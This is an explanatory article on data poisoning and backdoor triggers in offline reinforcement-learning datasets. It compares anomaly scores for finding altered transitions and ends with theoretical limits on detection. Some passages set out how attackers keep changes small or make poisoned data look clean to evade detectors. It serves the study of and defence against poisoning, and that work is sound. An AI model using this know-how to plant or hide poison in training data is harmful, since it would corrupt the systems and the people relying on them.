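# Finding Poisoned Samples in Offline Reinforcement-Learning Datasets with Anomaly Scores

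## Recorded datasets, poisoning and how a detector is judged

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to choose actions from the rewards that follow them. In its usual online form, the agent acts in an environment (a game, a simulated robot, a road), observes the result and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent must learn a good way of behaving, its policy, entirely from a fixed file of experience that someone else recorded earlier. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial on the field, gives practical reasons for this approach. For example, nobody would let a half-trained policy treat patients, but hospitals already hold years of treatment histories that an agent could learn from.

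Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on recorded data, so anyone who can alter the data can alter what the agent learns. This kind of attack is called data poisoning. One defence gives every recorded step an anomaly score, which measures how unusual the step looks, and sets aside the steps with the highest scores. Researchers disagree about how well this can work. Some expect altered data to leave a trace that a good score will detect. Others think a careful attacker can make poisoned data look clean, and a third group would rather limit the harm from poisoned data than try to find it.

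### Transitions, values and the TD error

Each record in the dataset is a transition (s, a, r, s′), where s is the state the agent observed, a is the action it took, r is the reward it received and s′ is the next state. For a walking robot, the state is a list of joint positions and velocities. The transitions of one episode, in order, form a trajectory. *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) defines an offline dataset as a set of trajectories or, equivalently, as a set of transitions.

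Many algorithms learn a value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. Later rewards count for less: each further step multiplies them by a discount factor γ, often 0.99. If Q is right, the value of a step should equal its reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, is the amount by which a transition breaks that rule:

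δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), with the maximum taken over the next actions a′

Some algorithms use the value of the action their own policy would choose instead of the maximum. Some papers report only the absolute value of δ. Training adjusts Q to make these errors small across the dataset.

Suppose Q(s, a) is 10, the recorded reward is 1 and the best next value is 9.1. The error is then 1 + 9.009 − 10, or about 0.01. If someone changes the reward to 5, the error rises to about 4, which is one reason to think poison might be detectable. But training on the altered file pushes Q(s, a) towards 14, and once it gets there, the false transition fits the value function.

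The error also spreads to earlier steps, because the preceding transition uses Q(s, a) in its own target. An excess of 4 becomes 3.96 one step earlier and, along an unbranching path, about 1.5 a hundred steps earlier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists this bootstrapping of errors into future errors among the difficulties of learning values with neural networks. In practice, clean transitions from similar states counteract the error, so one false reward usually has a smaller effect than this arithmetic suggests.

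### Why false data stays uncorrected

An online agent that overestimates an action's value will try the action, get a poor reward and revise the estimate. Levine and colleagues point out that an offline agent cannot do this, and that its errors accumulate over training iterations. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes the missing step as a form of self-correction, and *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise explains that offline agents cannot correct their estimates because they get no new actions or rewards.

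All of these works address unintentional error, in which a network overestimates the value of actions absent from the data. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, extend the argument to deliberate falsification, where the problem seems worse. The standard protection in offline learning is conservatism, which means keeping the policy close to the recorded actions or lowering the estimated value of actions outside the record. This guards against overestimation but does much less against false records, because they are part of the data that the policy is kept close to. Zhao and colleagues observe that conservative methods implicitly assume a benign dataset. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, warn that constraining a policy to stay close to corrupted data can itself lower performance or shift the policy away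 from its original objective.

### The benchmark data

Most experiments on poisoning use *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a public collection of datasets built for comparing offline algorithms. They repeatedly use three simulated robots and a driving task in the CARLA simulator. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) still uses all three robots. The dimensions below come from *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022), a study of backdoor attacks, and the sizes of the robot datasets come from the original D4RL release.

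| Task | Aim | State | Action | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Make a one-legged robot hop forward fast | 11 numbers | 3 numbers | medium 1,000,000; medium-replay 200,920; medium-expert 2,000,000 |
| HalfCheetah | Make a two-legged, flat robot run forward fast | 17 numbers | 6 numbers | medium 1,000,000; medium-replay 101,000; medium-expert 2,000,000 |
| Walker2D | Make a two-legged robot walk forward fast | 17 numbers | 6 numbers | medium 1,000,000; medium-replay 100,930; medium-expert 2,000,000 |
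| Carla-Lane | Keep a car in its lane without crashing | 48 × 48 colour image | 2 numbers | 100,000 |

The labels describe the behaviour that produced the data. For "medium", Fu and colleagues trained a policy online, stopped early and recorded a million steps of its mediocre behaviour. "Medium-replay" contains all the agent's experience up to that level, including its early failures. "Medium-expert" mixes expert and weaker behaviour in equal amounts. The choice of dataset affects anomaly scores, because a fall that is unusual among a million steps of steady walking may be common in a replay dataset. Many papers report performance on a normalised scale, where 0 is the return of random actions and 100 is the return of an expert.

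With a simulator, researchers can run the trained policy and measure how well it performs. They also poison the data themselves, so they know which transitions are false and can check a detector's answers. But unpoisoned data from a simulator is unusually tidy. Fu and colleagues note that their benchmark does not explore in depth the randomness found in environments such as finance or health care. A detector that raises few false alarms on simulated robots may well raise more on real sensor logs.

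### Who alters the data, and to what end

In *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is a malicious data provider or processor. Anyone can share recorded experience in this setting, and developers train on it to reduce costs. Gong and colleagues also count the maintainers who publish a dataset as possible attackers. Zhao and colleagues assume the attacker can change the states, actions and rewards of selected transitions, up to about 5% of the dataset, but cannot modify the training code, its settings or the environment.

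The attacker may simply want the trained policy to perform badly. Zhou and colleagues report that poisoning 1% of the data cut performance by 90%. Alternatively, the attacker may want to plant a backdoor trigger, a pattern in the training data that makes the trained policy misbehave when the pattern appears later. Gong and colleagues write this second goal as minimizing the sum of two distances: the poisoned policy's distance from a normal policy on ordinary states, and its distance from a policy that earns as little reward as possible on states that carry the trigger. Because the poisoned policy stays close to normal on ordinary states, a developer who tests the trained agent under ordinary conditions will probably see nothing wrong.

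The evidence available to a detector depends on when the data was poisoned. Liu, Cullen and colleagues distinguish poisoning during data collection from poisoning afterwards. If the attacker interferes while the robot is running, later steps follow from the interference, so the whole trajectory may be self-consistent. Editing a finished file changes the chosen transitions but not their neighbours.

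Some bad data is accidental. Yang and colleagues mention noisy sensors and annotators who make mistakes, and a high anomaly score could result from either an accident or an attack. In a poisoning experiment, flagging a real sensor fault would count as a false alarm, even though an engineer might want to know about it.

### Poisoning rate and perturbation size

Two quantities describe how much an attacker has changed a dataset. The poisoning rate, ρ, is the share of transitions that the attacker has altered. The perturbation size is how far an altered transition lies from the original. Papers sometimes write both as percentages, so "5%" might mean either that the attacker altered one transition in twenty or that each altered transition has moved by a twentieth of its value.

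*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) measures total corruption as the number of transitions × the corruption rate × the corruption size. For a HalfCheetah dataset of a million transitions, a rate of 20% and a size of 2.0 give 400,000. This measure is convenient for theory but doesn't distinguish a few large changes from many small ones. Altering 1% of transitions by 40 units gives the same total as altering 40% of them by one unit, though the first should be far easier to detect.

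Papers also measure the size of changes in different units. Yang and colleagues measure changes to states and actions in standard deviations of each dimension across the dataset, as do Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *ADG*, a method for repairing corrupted data. Zhou and colleagues instead cap each change at a fraction, usually 0.05, of the largest absolute value in that state or action. If the largest entry of a state is 4, a "5% perturbation" can move every entry by up to 0.2, which is enough to triple an entry of 0.1. There is no fixed conversion between this measure and standard deviations.

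A quoted corruption rate can understate the share of transitions that are corrupted. In the mixed corruption of Yang and colleagues, a rate of 10% means corrupting a separate random 10% for each of four elements: states, actions, rewards and next states. About 34% of transitions (1 − 0.9⁴) then have at least one false element, well above the range of roughly 1 to 10% in which a hidden attack is plausible.

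### Precision, recall and the base rate

A detector gives every transition an anomaly score and flags those above a threshold. Several numbers describe the result:

- Recall, or the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of poisoned transitions that the detector flags.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean transitions that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged transitions that are poisoned.
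- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall). It is low whenever either of them is low.
- AUC is the chance that a random poisoned transition scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means that the poison looks more ordinary than the clean data.

Precision depends on how much poison there is to find. Take N transitions, of which ρN are poisoned and (1 − ρ)N are clean. The detector flags ρN · TPR of the poisoned ones and (1 − ρ)N · FPR of the clean ones. Dividing the first number by the sum of both, N cancels:

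precision = ρ·TPR / (ρ·TPR + (1 − ρ)·FPR)

Consider a detector that most people would call good, with 90% recall and 5% false positives, on a million transitions.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned, flagged | Clean, flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% | 0.26 |
| 5% | 45,000 | 47,500 | 49% | 0.63 |
| 10% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 67% | 0.77 |

The detector is the same in every row. At a poisoning rate of 1%, more than five in six of its alarms are false because clean transitions outnumber poisoned ones by 99 to 1. To reach 50% precision at this poisoning rate with the same recall, it would have to cut its false-positive rate from 5% to 0.9%.

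AUC does not depend on ρ, so it does not reflect this problem. The detector's AUC is about 0.93 if straight lines join its one known operating point to the two extremes of flagging nothing and flagging everything. That sounds excellent, but a detector with this AUC can have a precision of 15%.

A filter with low precision can still be useful. Deleting everything flagged in the 1% case removes 9,000 of the 10,000 poisoned transitions and 5% of the clean ones, which lowers the poisoning rate to about 0.11%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on which clean transitions are lost. Losing a random 5% of a million steps may matter little, but filtering by anomaly score tends to remove rare events, and the policy may have few other examples of those to learn from.

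The natural baseline is random flagging. If a detector flags each transition with probability q, regardless of its content, then recall and false-positive rate both equal q, and precision equals the poisoning rate ρ. A precision of 8% is therefore eight times the baseline when ρ is 1%, 1.6 times when ρ is 5%, and below it when ρ is 10%. F1 also has a baseline that depends on ρ. Flagging everything gives a recall of 100% and an F1 of 2ρ/(1 + ρ), which is about 0.02, 0.10 and 0.18 at the three rates, so an F1 score means little without the poisoning rate.

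### False transitions and false datasets

All these measures concern which transitions are poisoned. It is often easier to tell whether a dataset has been poisoned at all, and that is enough for a developer who can discard the file and fetch another copy. A hospital with only one set of treatment records needs to know which transitions are poisoned.

Gong and colleagues note that an attacker who adds false transitions, instead of replacing true ones, changes the size of the dataset and makes the attack easier to notice. A wrong row count shows that someone has tampered with the file, but not which rows were added.

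Flags that are weak evidence about single transitions can also, taken together, be strong evidence that a file is poisoned. With a 5% false positive rate, the detector in the example should flag about 50,000 transitions in a clean file of a million. If the flags were independent, chance would move that total by only a few hundred. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the detector flags 58,500 transitions, far more than chance would explain, although most of those flags are still false.

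The inference holds only if the developer knows what a clean file looks like. This usually requires a clean reference set, a small body of data that the developer has checked and trusts. The reference set must also resemble the file under test. Neighbouring transitions are similar, so the number of flags varies more than it would if transitions were independent, and a change in who recorded the data can shift the false-positive rate. A clean dataset from a slightly different policy, with a false-positive rate of 6% instead of 5%, would produce 60,000 flags, more than the poisoned one.

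## The case for detection: how anomaly scores pick out altered transitions

To clean a poisoned dataset, a developer needs a score that ranks altered transitions above clean ones. There is a good argument that such a score should exist. The attacker can change the policy only through the training data, so if the attack works, the altered transitions must have pushed the network's weights in a direction that clean transitions would not. The developer has the same dataset and training algorithm, and can therefore measure those pushes.

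The argument gets stronger as the attacker alters fewer transitions, because each one has to be more extreme. To raise the average recorded reward for some action by 0.1, an attacker who controls 10% of the relevant transitions has to raise each altered reward by 1. An attacker who controls 1% has to raise each by 10. However, low poisoning rates also make high precision hard to reach.

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) makes a version of this argument for image classifiers. In poisoned data, the backdoor trigger alone strongly indicates the attacker's chosen label, so training amplifies the internal features that respond to the trigger. Poisoned images are therefore easier to distinguish from clean ones inside the trained network than as raw pixels. On this view, an undetectable attack would have to stop ordinary training from creating this difference.

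The argument is weakest where it goes from the altered transitions as a group to each one separately, because many small changes can together shift a policy even if none of them looks odd. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024) cap the size of every change so that altered transitions are harder to detect as anomalies. The argument therefore gives reason to expect a trace, but the trace may be smaller than the ordinary variation in clean data. Anomaly scores differ mainly in where they test for it.

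Detectors also differ in what they need from the developer. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unusual data in reinforcement learning, defines a detector as a model fitted to normal trajectories that gives each step of a new trajectory a score, z. A higher z means stronger evidence of an anomaly at that step. The detector uses only the recorded data, not the simulator. Under this definition, the developer needs a clean reference set, as is usual for diffusion-based detectors. Several older scores run directly on the suspect dataset and rely on most of it being clean.

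### Scores on the raw numbers

The simplest scores treat a transition as a list of numbers. A Hopper transition has 26 of them (11 for the state, 3 for the action, 1 for the reward and 11 for the next state), and a HalfCheetah transition has 41. Isolation Forest and Local Outlier Factor are two standard methods for finding unusual lists.

Isolation Forest measures how easily random cuts separate a point from the rest. It builds many trees, each from a small random subsample. In the standard procedure, as described in *RIFT* (2026), the algorithm picks a random feature at each node and a random threshold between that feature's smallest and largest values at the node, then splits the points at that threshold. It stops when every point is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth. The path length h(x) is the number of cuts between the root and the place where x ends up. An outlier usually has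 a short path because random thresholds often fall in the empty space around it.

The score compares the average path length with what a random tree would give. *Hybrid Autoencoder-Isolation Forest approach for time series anomaly detection* (2026), which applies the method to records from a particle accelerator, writes it as:

s(x, n) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n)), with c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

Here E[h(x)] is the average over all trees, n is the number of points in a tree, and H(m) is roughly ln(m) + 0.577. With 256 points per tree, c(n) is about 10.2. A transition whose average path is 10.2 cuts long gets a score of 0.5, and one whose average path is 5 cuts long gets 0.71. A developer who expects 5% of the file to be poisoned can flag the transitions with the top 5% of scores.

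The method assumes that anomalies are few and that they differ from normal points in features the trees are likely to cut. The second assumption is a problem for long transitions. An attacker who changes only the reward of a HalfCheetah transition alters just one of its 41 numbers. Along a path of eight cuts, the chance that the algorithm never picks the reward is (40/41)⁸, or 82%, so the false reward would affect the path in fewer than one tree in five.

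Similar anomalies can also hide one another, an effect known as masking. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a subsample of 256 transitions contains about 13 altered ones. If these are nearly identical, the trees need many cuts to separate them, so their paths are longer and they look less anomalous. At a rate of 1%, the subsample would contain only two or three. Small subsamples reduce masking because they contain fewer altered transitions.

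Local Outlier Factor compares each point with its neighbours instead of with the whole dataset. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, in *LOF* (2000), motivate it with a drawing of a loose cluster of 400 points, a dense cluster of 100, and two outliers. One outlier is far from everything, and the other is just outside the dense cluster, at a distance that would be normal between points in the loose one. No single distance threshold can flag this second outlier without also flagging many ordinary points in the loose cluster. Robot data could easily have the same structure, with steady walking packed densely and stumbles spread thinly.

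The score takes four steps, for a number of neighbours k that the user chooses:

- The k-distance of a point o is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour.
- The reachability distance from p to o is the larger of o's k-distance and the actual distance between them. This smooths out random variation among very close points.
- The local reachability density of p is 1 divided by its average reachability distance to its k nearest neighbours.
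- The LOF of p is the average, over those neighbours, of the neighbour's density divided by p's density.

If a transition's average reachability distance is 0.6 and its neighbours' averages are all 0.2, its LOF is 3. Breunig and colleagues prove that a point deep inside a tight cluster has an LOF close to 1.

Their proof also applies to a tight cluster of altered transitions. At a 5% poisoning rate, a file of a million transitions contains 50,000 altered ones. If these resemble one another, the 20 nearest neighbours of each may all be altered too, and then each will have an LOF near 1. The scores also depend on scaling, because distances combine joint angles, velocities and rewards, and whichever has the widest spread will dominate unless the developer rescales them first.

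### Scores on a network's internal features

Tran and colleagues also tried their method directly on pixels, but the signal was too weak to detect. They and other researchers therefore look at activations, the numbers that a trained network computes internally for each input.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues explain the idea with street signs in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). An attacker puts a sticker on images of stop signs and labels them as speed limits. The trained network then gives the same answer for a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with the sticker, but it uses the features of speed limits for the first and the features of stop signs together with the sticker for the second. This difference should show up in the network's activations.

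To find poisoned examples, Chen and colleagues train a network on the untrusted data and record the last hidden layer's activations for every training example. They then group the examples by label. For each label, they use independent component analysis to reduce each example's activations to a few numbers, and k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the examples into two clusters.

K-means returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison, so the developer has to decide whether one of them is poison. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, clean classes split roughly in half, while poison formed a small cluster about as large as its share of the class. The test that needs the least computation flags a cluster smaller than the largest share an attacker could plausibly control. Another test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data.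 When there is no clean data for comparison, Chen and colleagues suggest treating the smaller cluster as suspect if the score exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. The test that needs the most computation retrains the network without the suspect cluster and then classifies the removed examples. If the network assigns most of them to another class, such as stop signs, their labels were probably false.

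Spectral signatures, the method of Tran and colleagues, give each example its own score instead of assigning it to a cluster. Let R(x) be the list of activations for example x in some late layer, and R̄ the average list for its class. The algorithm subtracts R̄ from every list, stacks the results into a matrix and finds its top singular vector v, the direction in which the class varies most. The score is the squared projection onto that direction:

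τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

The developer supplies an upper bound ε on the share of poisoned examples, removes the 1.5ε share of examples with the highest scores in each class, and retrains from scratch. If the bound equals the true share, at least a third of the removed examples are clean.

The score works if v points from the clean examples towards the poisoned ones. If their averages lie a distance Δ apart, mixing them adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)Δ² along the line between them. When Tran and colleagues added mislabelled planes to a class of birds, the largest singular value rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the next largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. They also prove that the two groups are separable if Δ² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² bounds the variance within either group in any direction. The distance this guarantee requires grows as the poisoning rate falls, from about 8σ at 10% to 11σ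 at 5% and 24σ at 1%. These distances are probably larger than necessary, since Tran and colleagues did not try to optimise the constant.

Later papers have changed the details. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses the plain projection instead of its square and flags scores well above the mean. Because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, this version needs a way to decide which end is suspicious. The image triggers in the earlier work were single pixels or tiny shapes of one colour. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) reports that a single direction was not always enough for backdoors in program code, so its score combines the projections onto the top k directions, with k set to 10 in the experiments.

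### What is lost without classes

Activation clustering and the spectral method both look for examples that differ from others with the same label. A robot's action is a list of continuous numbers, so it has no label to sort by. Gong and colleagues adapted activation clustering by pooling normal and triggered observations. They took the activations for each observation from the agent's penultimate layer, reduced them to three numbers and ran k-means with two clusters. They labelled a cluster as triggered if it held less than 35% of the total. For the spectral method, they set the number of removals at 1.2 times the number of poisoned items, but a real defender would not know how many items were poisoned.

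Pooling changes which difference in the data is likely to be largest. For a walking robot, it may be the difference between a foot on the ground and a foot in the air. K-means would then split the data by phase of the step, and the two clusters may differ in size. If 30% of the observations fall in one phase, the 35% rule flags all of them. Even if that cluster contained all the poisoned samples, precision at a 5% poisoning rate would be 5/30, or 17%.

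The spectral method has a similar problem, because its top direction may follow the robot's gait. At a 5% rate, poison that lies off the gait direction adds a variance of 0.0475Δ² in its own direction. This exceeds the variance from the gait only if Δ is at least 4.6 times the standard deviation along the gait direction. Clean variation is usually smaller within a single image class, so poison stands out at a smaller distance. The retraining test has no obvious equivalent either, since there is no other class to which a retrained model could assign a removed transition.

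A developer could create artificial classes by dividing the range of each action number into low, middle and high. HalfCheetah has six action numbers, which gives 3⁶ = 729 classes. A file of a million transitions would average about 1,370 per class, with about 69 of them poisoned if a 5% attack were spread evenly. That may be enough data to cluster. But the backdoor of Gong and colleagues is untargeted. Its harmful action depends on the state, and no single class is the target, as "speed limit" is in the street-sign attack.

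A policy network usually receives only the state, and a Q-network receives the state and action. Neither takes the recorded reward or next state as input. If the attacker changes only the reward, the altered transition produces the same activations as the original would in the same network. Scores computed from these activations therefore cannot single out a transition if only its reward is false, though they might find a trigger in the observations.

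### Gradient scores

In *Backpropagated Gradient Representations for Anomaly Detection*, Kwon, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2020) use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then tries to reconstruct it. They train it only on normal images, so it tends to reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly, and the reconstruction error serves as an anomaly score. Their method, GradCon, also uses the gradient of that error, which describes how the network's weights would have to change to reconstruct the image better.

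The gradient contains information that the error does not, because two inputs with the same error can require different changes to the weights. For example, an autoencoder trained on handwritten zeros can reproduce the curves of a five but not its straight edges. Learning those edges would change the weights in a direction that training on zeros did not.

The full score is:

score = L + β · L_grad, with L_grad = −(average over decoder layers of the cosine similarity between g and ḡ)

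L is the reconstruction error. For each layer of the decoder, the half of the network that does the reconstruction, g is the sample's gradient and ḡ is the average gradient from training. The cosine similarity is 1 if g and ḡ point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. Because of the minus sign, a sample whose gradient differs more in direction from the average gets a higher score. The size of the gradient has no effect on this term.

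The training loss also includes L_grad, with a weight α of 0.03, to encourage the gradients of normal images to line up. For scoring, Kwon and colleagues set β to 4α, or 0.12, because they often found the gradient term more useful than the reconstruction error. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the gradient term had an average AUC of 0.66, against 0.55 for the reconstruction error from the same network.

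Zhou and colleagues cite GradCon in their work on poisoning offline datasets. One advantage it has there over activation clustering is that an autoencoder can take a whole transition as input, including the reward and next state. But the weight on GradCon's gradient term, β = 0.12, comes from work on images. The term is β times a cosine, so it can change the score by at most 0.12 in either direction. If reconstruction errors on robot data are typically around 1, this term will hardly matter. A developer could increase β, but it is hard to choose a good value without known examples of poison.

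GradCon also depends on clean training data. If the developer trains the autoencoder on the suspect file, the autoencoder learns to reconstruct the altered transitions too, and their gradients become part of the average. If 5% of the transitions are altered, they may have little effect on the average direction, but their reconstruction error will probably fall.

### Scores on values

The TD error, δ, is specific to reinforcement learning and depends on every part of the transition. It also roughly measures how strongly a transition changes the network's weights, which the argument for detection relies on. If a Q-network trains on the loss ½δ² with the target held fixed, the transition's gradient is −δ times the gradient of Q(s, a), so a larger |δ| produces a larger change, other things being equal. Zhao and colleagues therefore use |δ| to estimate a transition's effect on the value function.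 They cite prioritized experience replay, an earlier training method based on the same quantity.

*DeepADMR* (2023) uses the TD error to detect anomalies in mobile network routing, because the error should be small in environments like those used for training and grow when observations no longer match expectations. But it monitors a trained system in operation, where new observations do not change the value function. There appears to be no published test of whether the TD error can detect poisoned transitions in an offline dataset, so the case for using it that way is theoretical.

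The Q-network's errors on false transitions shrink as it trains on them. The developer could measure errors early in training, but the network fits clean transitions badly then too. The developer could instead train the Q-network on a clean reference set, so that it doesn't fit the poison. However, a small reference set covers few situations, and clean transitions outside them may also have large errors.

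A transition's anomaly score probably depends on which of its elements the attacker changed. Yang and colleagues added random noise of one standard deviation to 30% of the transitions in a Hopper dataset and examined the targets that the Q-network learns from, r + γV(s′), where V is the estimated value of a state. Noise in the next states gave the targets a heavy-tailed distribution, with many extreme values, while noise in the rewards barely changed the distribution. One likely reason is that a single reward is small compared with the value of all the rewards that follow. This suggests that a TD score would detect false next states more easily than false rewards. However, 30% is three times the highest rate at which a hidden attack is plausible.

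Clean transitions can also have large TD errors. Suppose a robot is hopping well and Q estimates its future reward at 80. It then lands badly, collects a reward of 1 and falls, which ends the episode. The TD error is 1 − 80 = −79, even though nobody altered the transition. Adding 4 to the reward of a transition that Q had predicted correctly gives an error of only 4. Zhao and colleagues associate high errors in clean data with bottleneck states, where the value estimate fits the environment worst and the learning signal is strongest. A filter that deletes the transitions with the largest errors could therefore remove the most useful part of the dataset.

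Some errors remain however well the network is trained. For example, the same action might lead half the time to a state worth 90 and half the time to one worth 110. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the targets are 90.1 and 109.9. The best single estimate is 100, so each of these clean transitions has an error of 9.9.

Disagreement among Q-networks can replace the error as an anomaly score. The developer trains several networks from different random starting points and measures the spread of their estimates of Q(s, a). The networks should agree if the data determine the value clearly, but contradictory records may make their estimates diverge. Yang and colleagues found that the variance across such an ensemble was larger on attacked data than on clean data.

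But networks also disagree where data are scarce, so a rare stumble can score as high as a false record. And because Q(s, a) depends only on the state and action, two transitions that share both get the same score even if one has a true reward and the other a false one. Disagreement can therefore be used to find a suspicious region of the data, but not to identify which transitions in that region are false.

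*Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents TRACER, a method that partly avoids this problem. TRACER learns a distribution of possible returns for each state, action and reward, so a false reward can change the result directly. It measures uncertainty by the distribution's entropy, which is higher when the possible returns are more spread out. Yang, Wang and colleagues argue that corrupted data often produce higher entropy, so TRACER gives high-entropy transitions less weight in training instead of deleting them. A rare but true transition could also lose weight this way.

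### One altered transition under each score

For example, suppose a dataset records a cart moving on a straight track. The state is the cart's speed, between 0 and 4, and the action is a push between −1 and 1. The next speed is the old speed plus the push, and the reward equals the next speed. The dataset holds 10,000 transitions spread evenly over the possible speeds and pushes. In one transition, the speed is 1 and the push is −0.5, so the next speed and the reward should both be 0.5, but the attacker has changed the reward to 3.5. Each value in the altered transition is common in the dataset, but a reward of 3.5 is impossible with that speed and push.

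Isolation Forest cannot separate this transition with one cut, because many fast transitions also have rewards around 3.5. But suppose an early cut keeps only transitions with a next speed below 1.5. The true rewards in that group are all below 1.5, while the false one is 3.5. If the next cut is on the reward, it has about a 57% chance (2/3.5) of falling in the gap between 1.5 and 3.5. Each transition has only four numbers, so the trees cut on the reward fairly often, and the altered transition's path will probably be shorter than average.

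Local Outlier Factor (LOF) gives a much clearer result. The altered transition is about 2.3 from the nearest possible clean one, while a typical clean transition's 20 nearest neighbours are within about 0.1, so the altered transition's LOF is around 20. If the attacker had raised the reward by 3 in 500 closely similar transitions, each one's nearest neighbours would have been other altered transitions, and its LOF would have dropped to about 1.

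Activation clustering and spectral signatures would miss the change if applied to a policy network. The network receives only the speed, which is still 1, so its activations are the same as for the true record.

Suppose GradCon's autoencoder has learned from clean data that the next speed equals the speed plus the push, and that the reward equals the next speed. Suppose also that it returns the consistent transition closest to its input. For the transition whose reward was falsely raised by 3, it returns a speed of 1.6, a push of 0.1, and a next speed and reward of 1.7. The mean squared error is 1.35, compared with almost 0 for clean transitions, and the gradient term can change the score by only 0.12. If the reward were raised by just 0.1, the error would be 0.0015, and the score would depend almost entirely on the direction of the gradient.

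A Q-network trained on clean data gives the altered transition a TD error of 3 and its unaltered neighbours errors near 0. If the developer trains on the suspect file instead, the errors depend on how many similar transitions are altered. If one of 20 otherwise identical transitions is altered, Q rises by 0.15, leaving errors of 2.85 on the altered transition and −0.15 on the others. If 10 of the 20 are altered, every error is 1.5 in absolute value, so altered and unaltered transitions get the same score. Disagreement among Q-networks gives all 20 the same score in both cases, because they have the same speed and push.

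## The case that poison can pass as clean data

Every anomaly score relies on some difference between altered and clean transitions. An attacker can keep that difference small, which puts a mathematical limit on how well any score can tell them apart, however much computation the developer uses.

### A limit on scores for single transitions

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common.

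Let p be the density of clean transitions, q the density of altered ones, and A the set of transitions that a detector flags. Recall is the probability of A under q, and the false-positive rate is the probability of A under p. Therefore:

recall − false-positive rate = ∫ over A of (q − p) ≤ ∫ over {q > p} of (q − p) = TV(p, q)

The inequality holds because the integral is smaller if A includes regions where q is below p or leaves out regions where q is above p. The best possible detector therefore flags exactly the transitions where q exceeds p. A developer would have to know both densities to build it.

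If the distance is 0.1 and the developer accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, recall is at most 11%. In a file of a million transitions with a poisoning rate of 1%, the detector catches at most 1,100 of the 10,000 altered transitions and also flags 9,900 clean ones, so its precision is at most 10%. Maximum precision rises to 37% at a poisoning rate of 5% and 55% at 10%. The AUC is at most 0.595 regardless of the poisoning rate.

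### What the limit leaves open

The limit applies to transitions judged one at a time. An attacker could overwrite one transition with a real one copied from elsewhere in the file. The copy looks normal by itself, but its next state does not match the state in the following record. If the file is in time order, a developer can find this mismatch by comparing neighbouring records, without any model.

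The limit also depends on which variables the score uses. Clean and poisoned data may have similar distributions of states but very different distributions of whole transitions, and including more variables never reduces the distance between the distributions. A score that checks whether the next state follows from the state and action can therefore, at best, detect more poison than one that uses the state alone. In a simulator without randomness, each state and action allow only one next state, so any false next state is detectable in principle, however close it is to the true one. The limit therefore protects an attacker mainly where the data are noisy or the developer's model of the environment is inaccurate.

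Tests on the whole dataset can also detect poisoning when individual flags can't, because many weak flags together can provide strong evidence. In the example above, the poisoned file produces 11,000 flags and a clean one about 10,000, a difference that would be unlikely to arise by chance if transitions were independent. Zhou and colleagues attack the dataset's coverage of rare behaviour patterns, which is a property of the whole dataset rather than of any single transition.

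Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a limit for whole datasets. A detector has to decide whether N independent samples are clean or poisoned, with both equally likely beforehand. Even if it knows both distributions exactly, its probability of error is at least:

½ − ½ · ρ · N · TV(p, q)

With a million transitions, a poisoning rate of 1% and a distance of 0.1, this expression is far below zero, so it rules nothing out. It becomes an obstacle only at distances below about 0.0001.

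Real developers do not know how the attacker altered the data, and Pichler and colleagues' result for this case is much more pessimistic. They show that if records can take infinitely many values, every detector does no better than guessing for some clean distribution and some attack. This holds even if the detector knows the clean distribution exactly and the altered records are almost entirely different from clean ones.

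Suppose clean records are spread evenly over all possible values, and the attacker draws altered records from a secret, random 0.1% of those values. The distance between the two distributions is 0.999, but to someone without the secret list, the altered records look ordinary, except that some repeat too often. A Hopper transition has 26 numbers. If each takes 32 bits, the formula of Pichler and colleagues requires more than 10¹²³ transitions before a detector can guarantee an error rate of 10%.

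This is a worst case. The attack in the theorem need not do any harm, whereas the argument for detection was that harmful data must push the network in an unusual direction. Robot data is also far from evenly spread, because joint positions and velocities obey physical laws. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific cases, but conclude that a detector has to assume something about the data or the attack.

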